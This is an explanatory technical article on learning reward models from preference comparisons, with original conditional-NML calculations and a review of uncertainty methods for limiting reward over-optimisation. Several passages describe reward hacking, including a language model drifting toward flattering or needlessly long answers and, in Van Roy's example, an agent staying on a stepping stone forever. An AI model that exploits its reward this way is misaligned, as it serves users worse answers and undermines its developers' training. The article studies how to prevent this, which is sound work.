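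## Learning rewards from preference comparisons

Developers of language models rarely have measured scores to learn from. Instead, they show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a *reward model*, a network that tends to give preferred answers higher scores. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Like other methods that optimize a learned score, this training can exploit the score's errors.

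### Scores from choices

The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a score s and sets

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Adding the same number to every score does not change these probabilities. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the different arguments that lead to this formula. The main alternative, Thurstone's model, replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution.

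A reward model uses a neural network to compute the score from the prompt and the answer. Training minimises the log loss on people's choices, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Each choice is a yes-or-no label, so conditional NML can in principle predict it.

The language model's own training usually maximises the reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its answers have moved from those of the original model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the reward. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5. Training then makes the overrated answer 1.6 times as likely as the other if β = 1, and 148 times as likely if β = 0.1.

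*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls a reward that perfectly reflects people's preferences the *gold reward*, and the trained model's imperfect version the *proxy reward*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that the two diverge as training continues. The proxy reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers does not, and the answers often become flattering or needlessly long. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) takes this divergence as its starting point.

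Chance gaps in the data are enough to cause this. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes two errors, in which poor answers look good by chance or decent answers look bad, and proves that many training methods suffer from both. The KL penalty limits the damage. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced it with a bonus for varied answers, and the language model exploited the reward even at very low learning rates, while training with the KL penalty stayed stable. But the penalty holds the model back equally from answers that people have judged many times and answers unlike any they have judged, which a measure of uncertainty could tell apart.

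### Conditional NML on a chain of comparisons

Nobody appears to have published work that applies NML to reward models trained on preferences, so the calculations below are original. They apply the definition of conditional NML to a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each item.

Suppose we know only that A beat B once, and we want to predict whether A would beat B again. If we refit with a second win for A, the gap between the two scores grows without limit, and the probability of a win for A approaches 1. If we refit with a win for B instead, each has one win, so their scores are equal and the probability of a win for B is ½. Normalizing these two probabilities gives A a 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3 chance of winning, the same as the prediction of heads for a coin that has landed heads once. Γ is 0.58 bits.

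Suppose A beat B and B beat C, but nobody has compared A with C. If A wins that comparison, the results fit the order A, B, C, and the refitted probability of A's win again approaches 1. If C wins, the results form a cycle in which each item has one win and one loss, so the best fit gives all three the same score and the refitted probability of C's win is ½. The normalized probability that A beats C is again 2/3.

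The same holds for a chain of any length. Let $d_1,\dots,d_k$ be the score differences along the chain. Once the last item beats the first, the refit maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(d_i)+\log\sigma\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{k}d_i\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The expression is concave and treats all the differences alike, so they are equal at the maximum, and setting the derivative to zero shows that they are all 0. One contrary judgement therefore cancels the whole chain, however long it is.

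Conditional NML gives an item that has never been compared a probability of ½ of beating any opponent, even one that has beaten a hundred others. Refitting can move the new item's score as far up or down as needed to fit either label, so both refitted probabilities approach 1 and Γ is 1 bit.

Bayesian inference gives different predictions, which the table shows for independent normal priors on the scores with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 or 3.

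| Data | Question | Conditional NML | Bayes, s.d. 1 | Bayes, s.d. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A over B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A beat B | A over B | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| A beat B, B beat C | A over C | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| A beat B | A over newcomer D | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Both priors make A more likely to beat C after two links than to beat B after one, and both treat A's win as evidence that A would beat the newcomer. That seems sensible, since a player who has won a match is probably better than average. Conditional NML has no average player to compare A with. But the Bayesian answers depend heavily on the width of the prior, and as it grows, the second and third rows approach certainty from only one judgement per link.

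The constant 2/3 also depends on each link being judged only once. If people have judged every link twice, both times the same way, the predicted probability that the first item is preferred to the last is 0.75 for one link, 0.79 for two and 0.90 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the chain grows. A long chain is then strong evidence, whereas with one judgement per link it is no better than a single comparison.

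### From a comparison to a reward

A real reward model would need several changes, including a limit on the refits, as in classification, to keep a large network from fitting both labels. For example, only the last layer could be refit.

A comparison needs fewer refits than a multiple-choice question because it has only two labels. But training that samples eight answers to a prompt and compares every pair needs 28 comparisons, or 56 refits, for each prompt.

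The harder problem is that training usually needs a reward for a single answer, but conditional NML gives probabilities for pairs. After A beat B and B beat C, it gives odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. In a Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply along a chain, so the odds for A over C should be 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, but conditional NML gives 2 to 1. No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three predictions, so they don't define a reward for each answer.

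One way round this is to compare every answer with a fixed reference answer and use the probability of winning as the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends something similar for ordinary reward models. It finds that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off, and it uses the preference probabilities implicit in the reward model to achieve this. With conditional NML, however, the choice of reference would matter, as the score range does in design problems. An unfamiliar answer gets about ½, which penalizes it if the language model's usual answers beat the reference 80 per cent of the time, but encourages exploration if they beat it 20 per cent of the time.

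Some training methods need only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) notes that a model trained to estimate these differences directly is sufficient for two such methods, RLOO and GRPO. Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge, as the paper's title describes, also needs no reward for a single answer. Choosing which pairs to show people is a similar task, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses reward uncertainty to do it. Conditional NML would be easier to use for these two tasks than for the reward itself, because they only require ranking comparisons by Γ.

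### Ensembles

The most common measure of uncertainty in reward models is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately on the same data. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, found inconsistencies between reward models on many public data sets and attributed them to small data sets and randomness in training. The spread of an ensemble's scores measures this variation.

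The spread of scores across models can mislead, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. If one model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 5 and 4, both put the first answer ahead by 1, yet the standard deviation of each answer's score is 2.8. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore adds a penalty that keeps every model's scores centred near zero. The paper describes this step as often overlooked. Conditional NML avoids the problem because it works on the comparison between answers.

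According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that combining an ensemble's scores pessimistically reduced exploitation of the reward, and Eisenstein and colleagues found much the same but noted that the ensemble's members can fail in the same way. For example, if every member has learned to score longer answers higher, they will all agree on a high score for a long, bad answer.

Some methods estimate uncertainty with less computation than an ensemble. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) calculates uncertainty from the reward model's internal features, and trains the language model to do well under unfavourable rewards within the uncertain range. The method reduced over-optimisation on a dialogue data set and a summarisation data set in an evaluation that included human judgements, which is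 more direct evidence than a good fit to held-out comparisons.

### A bell curve around the last layer

The *Laplace approximation* fits one model and then replaces the posterior over its weights with a bell curve centred on the fitted values. The curve is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied it to the last layer of a small reward model, a layer with about 512 weights. They used the uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers to compare, but not to lower any rewards. A larger reward model judged the pairs in place of humans.

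Guessing would predict 50 per cent of test preferences correctly. With 1,400 comparisons, their best setting predicted 59.7 per cent correctly and random choice of pairs 56.1 per cent, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.2 points. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent, from a single run each.

The larger gap only weakly supports seeking out uncertainty, because it came from the setting that chose rivals from among the strongest answers. The setting that chose the most uncertain rival reached only 58.7 per cent. The baseline also got worse with more data, which suggests that a single run is noisy. Cercola and colleagues trained about 6 million weights, so a bell curve over 512 of them leaves out most of the weights that the data could have changed.

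The Laplace approximation is closely related to conditional NML. Let z be the difference between the last-layer features of two answers, p the fitted probability that the first one wins, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, summed over the comparisons. The Laplace variance of the score difference is $u^2=z^\top H^{-1}z$. For a logistic model, the influence-function formula of Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi gives refitted probabilities of

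$$p\,[1+(1-p)^2u^2]\quad\text{and}\quad(1-p)\,[1+p^2u^2],$$

and their sum gives

$$\Gamma\approx\log\left[1+p(1-p)u^2\right].$$

Both methods therefore use the same matrix, but they reduce confidence by different amounts. If p = 0.9 and u = 2, conditional NML lowers the probability to about 0.69, and averaging over the Laplace bell curve lowers it to about 0.80.

The factor p(1 − p) is a serious drawback for reward learning. With u = 2, Γ is 1 bit when p is 0.5 but only 0.06 bits when p is 0.99. Training moves a language model towards answers that the reward model rates as almost certainly better, and this version of Γ is nearly zero for those answers, however uncertain the scores are. The formula is a first-order approximation, and a full refit might give a larger Γ. Still, u is a better penalty for uncertain rewards than Γ in this setting.

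### Rewards with a spread of their own

A third approach gives each answer a distribution of rewards, usually a normal one with mean r and standard deviation s. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds on a model in which the probability that the first answer wins depends on

$$\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}.$$

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this ratio unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the uncertainty. The paper adds anchor labels to the comparisons.

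*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) reports that a model cannot learn its uncertainty from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss, even if the network has an extra output for uncertainty. This standard loss contains only the difference between two scores, so the extra output has no effect on it. Its model instead learns from ratings of several attributes of each answer. Hahami and colleagues describe a method from 2025 that learns a reward distribution from ordinary comparisons and lowers the reward where the distribution is wide. This is compatible with the 2024 finding because the method changes the likelihood so that the spread of the distribution affects the predicted choice.

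In either case, a learned spread mostly describes how much people's choices vary, so *RewardUQ* classifies it as aleatoric uncertainty. Collecting more judgements of an answer people disagree about would not shrink the spread, and nothing in the training makes it grow for answers unlike those in the data. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* therefore adds an ensemble to measure epistemic uncertainty.

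### No clear winner among the methods

*RewardUQ* compares the uncertainty estimates of four designs, whereas most studies test one method and report how well the language model does afterwards. It lists ensembles, Laplace approximations, learned spreads and the gap between two scores as the existing approaches, but not NML.

| Design | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
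| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of low-rank changes to the language model |
| Dropout | 20 random deletions of features in one fine-tuned model |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for a single linear layer |

Each design gives an answer a score with an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. The authors trained on three sets of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. The underlying language models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters.

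The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads on the smallest training set. The choice of initial language model mattered more than the method. Designs that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the authors attribute to overconfidence.

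The success of the linear head is mildly encouraging for NML. To save computation, *RewardUQ* leaves the factor p(1 − p) out of H, so the squared uncertainty is a regularised form of the leverage h, evaluated at one answer's features. In linear regression, conditional NML gives Γ = log(1 + h), which ranks inputs in the same order as h. An NML-like quantity may therefore already be among the better measures available. *RewardUQ* does not train a language model with any of these estimates, so its comparison cannot show which one best prevents exploitation.

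### One formula for pessimism

Given a distribution of rewards for an answer, the designer still has to turn it into one number. Hahami and colleagues derive

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

by imagining an adversary who may replace the distribution with a worse one but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. A large β makes changes expensive and gives the average reward. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it gives exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$. The three rules that Coste and colleagues had proposed for ensembles (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) are thus special cases or approximations of one expression.

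Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2, and the other two score it −1.

| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

The average is 1.4. At β = 0.2, the normal approximation falls well below the lowest score from any model, and nothing in the ensemble justifies a value that low. Hahami and colleagues point this out but still recommend the approximation as a default, because small ensembles estimate the finer shape of the distribution badly. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 per cent.

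Setting the penalty from β removes one number that developers otherwise tune, but the benefit is limited because β then controls both how far the language model may move and how much the designer distrusts the reward. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that these two quantities need not be equal. They also use a Bayesian argument to derive an optimistic version, with both minus signs changed to plus signs, so the derivation alone is not a reason to choose caution over exploration. The paper contains no experiments, and they stress that the formula is only as informative as the distribution put into it.

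Conditional NML alone would not supply a suitable distribution, because it gives the same winning probability to an answer that nobody has judged and to one that has won 500 of 1,000 comparisons. If the reward is 1 for beating a reference answer and 0 for losing to it, the formula with β = 1 gives both answers a reward of 0.38, unless the designer also uses Γ.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the simpler rule of subtracting the uncertainty from the fitted reward. It measures the uncertainty relative to a reference point, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The paper also writes this uncertainty as Γ, but its Γ is a statistical error bound, not the predictive regret.

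### How far the case for NML carries over

*Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (Zhou, 2020) recommended conditional NML for inputs unlike the training data, and an optimised language model produces many such inputs. Conditional NML could be useful for learning from preferences because it needs no prior, has a worst-case guarantee, and measures uncertainty separately at each query.

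The lack of a prior matters least, because even small Bradley–Terry models usually benefit from some preference for moderate scores. In the simulations in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024), a penalty on large scores predicted new comparisons much more accurately than plain maximum likelihood. Adding such a penalty to the refits brings the prior back, so the method is no longer free of arbitrary choices. Suppose A has beaten B once, and the penalty matches a normal prior with standard deviation 1. In Zhou and Levine's form of conditional NML, the penalty lowers the predicted probability that A beats B again from 0.67 to 0.60. It also lowers Γ for two items that nobody has compared from 1 bit to 0.41 bits. A Bayesian with the same prior predicts 0.64 for A, so the penalised method is more cautious.

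The guarantee concerns log loss on one label, which doesn't account for what is at stake. The loss for predicting the wrong winner is the same whether the worse answer is clumsy or dangerous. A low average log loss also doesn't ensure that a search will avoid overrated answers. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000. If each of those errors adds 10 bits of log loss, the average loss rises by only 0.001 bits. Someone who generates 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score has a 63 per cent chance of generating at least one overrated answer, and will probably choose it if so. The guarantee for conditional NML does cover that answer, but where Γ is 1 bit, always predicting one half would also satisfy it.

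Conditional NML gives a useful, separate uncertainty estimate for each query, as do ensembles and Laplace approximations. Unlike them, it directly tests whether the model could have fit the opposite judgement. This could reveal uncertainty that a Gaussian centred on one set of weights misses. An experiment could check this by comparing Γ from actual refits with the designs in *RewardUQ*, then using each to train a language model.

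Such experiments would not help when people's judgements are consistently mistaken. If people choose a flattering answer over an accurate one in all 1,000 comparisons, conditional NML predicts the same choice with probability 0.999, and Γ is 0.001 bits. Ensembles and Laplace approximations would be equally confident.

A wrong model of choice has a similar effect. Suppose people always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they attend to a different quality in each pair, and the data contain 100 judgements of each pair. No set of scores can represent this cycle, so the best fit gives all three options the same score. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is then about one half, although the true value is 1, and Γ is only about 0.01 bits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical survey, adds that comparisons often come from people with different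 preferences, and that developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones. Any guarantee therefore has to allow for both dependent data and a wrong model.

Small but consistent errors in a learned reward can do great harm. Van Roy describes an environment with a common state whose reward is 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. After each visit to the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in the common state. If the goal's reward is 20 and the wait lasts about 100 steps, going back and forth yields an average reward of roughly 0.19 per step. But if the learned reward gives the stepping stone +1, because people liked to see the agent approaching the goal, the agent maximizes the learned reward by staying on the stepping stone forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

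The usual model of choice assumes that people compare only the rewards collected during each stretch of behaviour. As a remedy, Van Roy proposes a model, developed with Marklund, that also includes the value of the situation in which the stretch ends. It learns both the rewards and these values from people's choices. The model can then explain why a person likes to see the agent near the goal without assuming that they value the stepping stone for its own sake.
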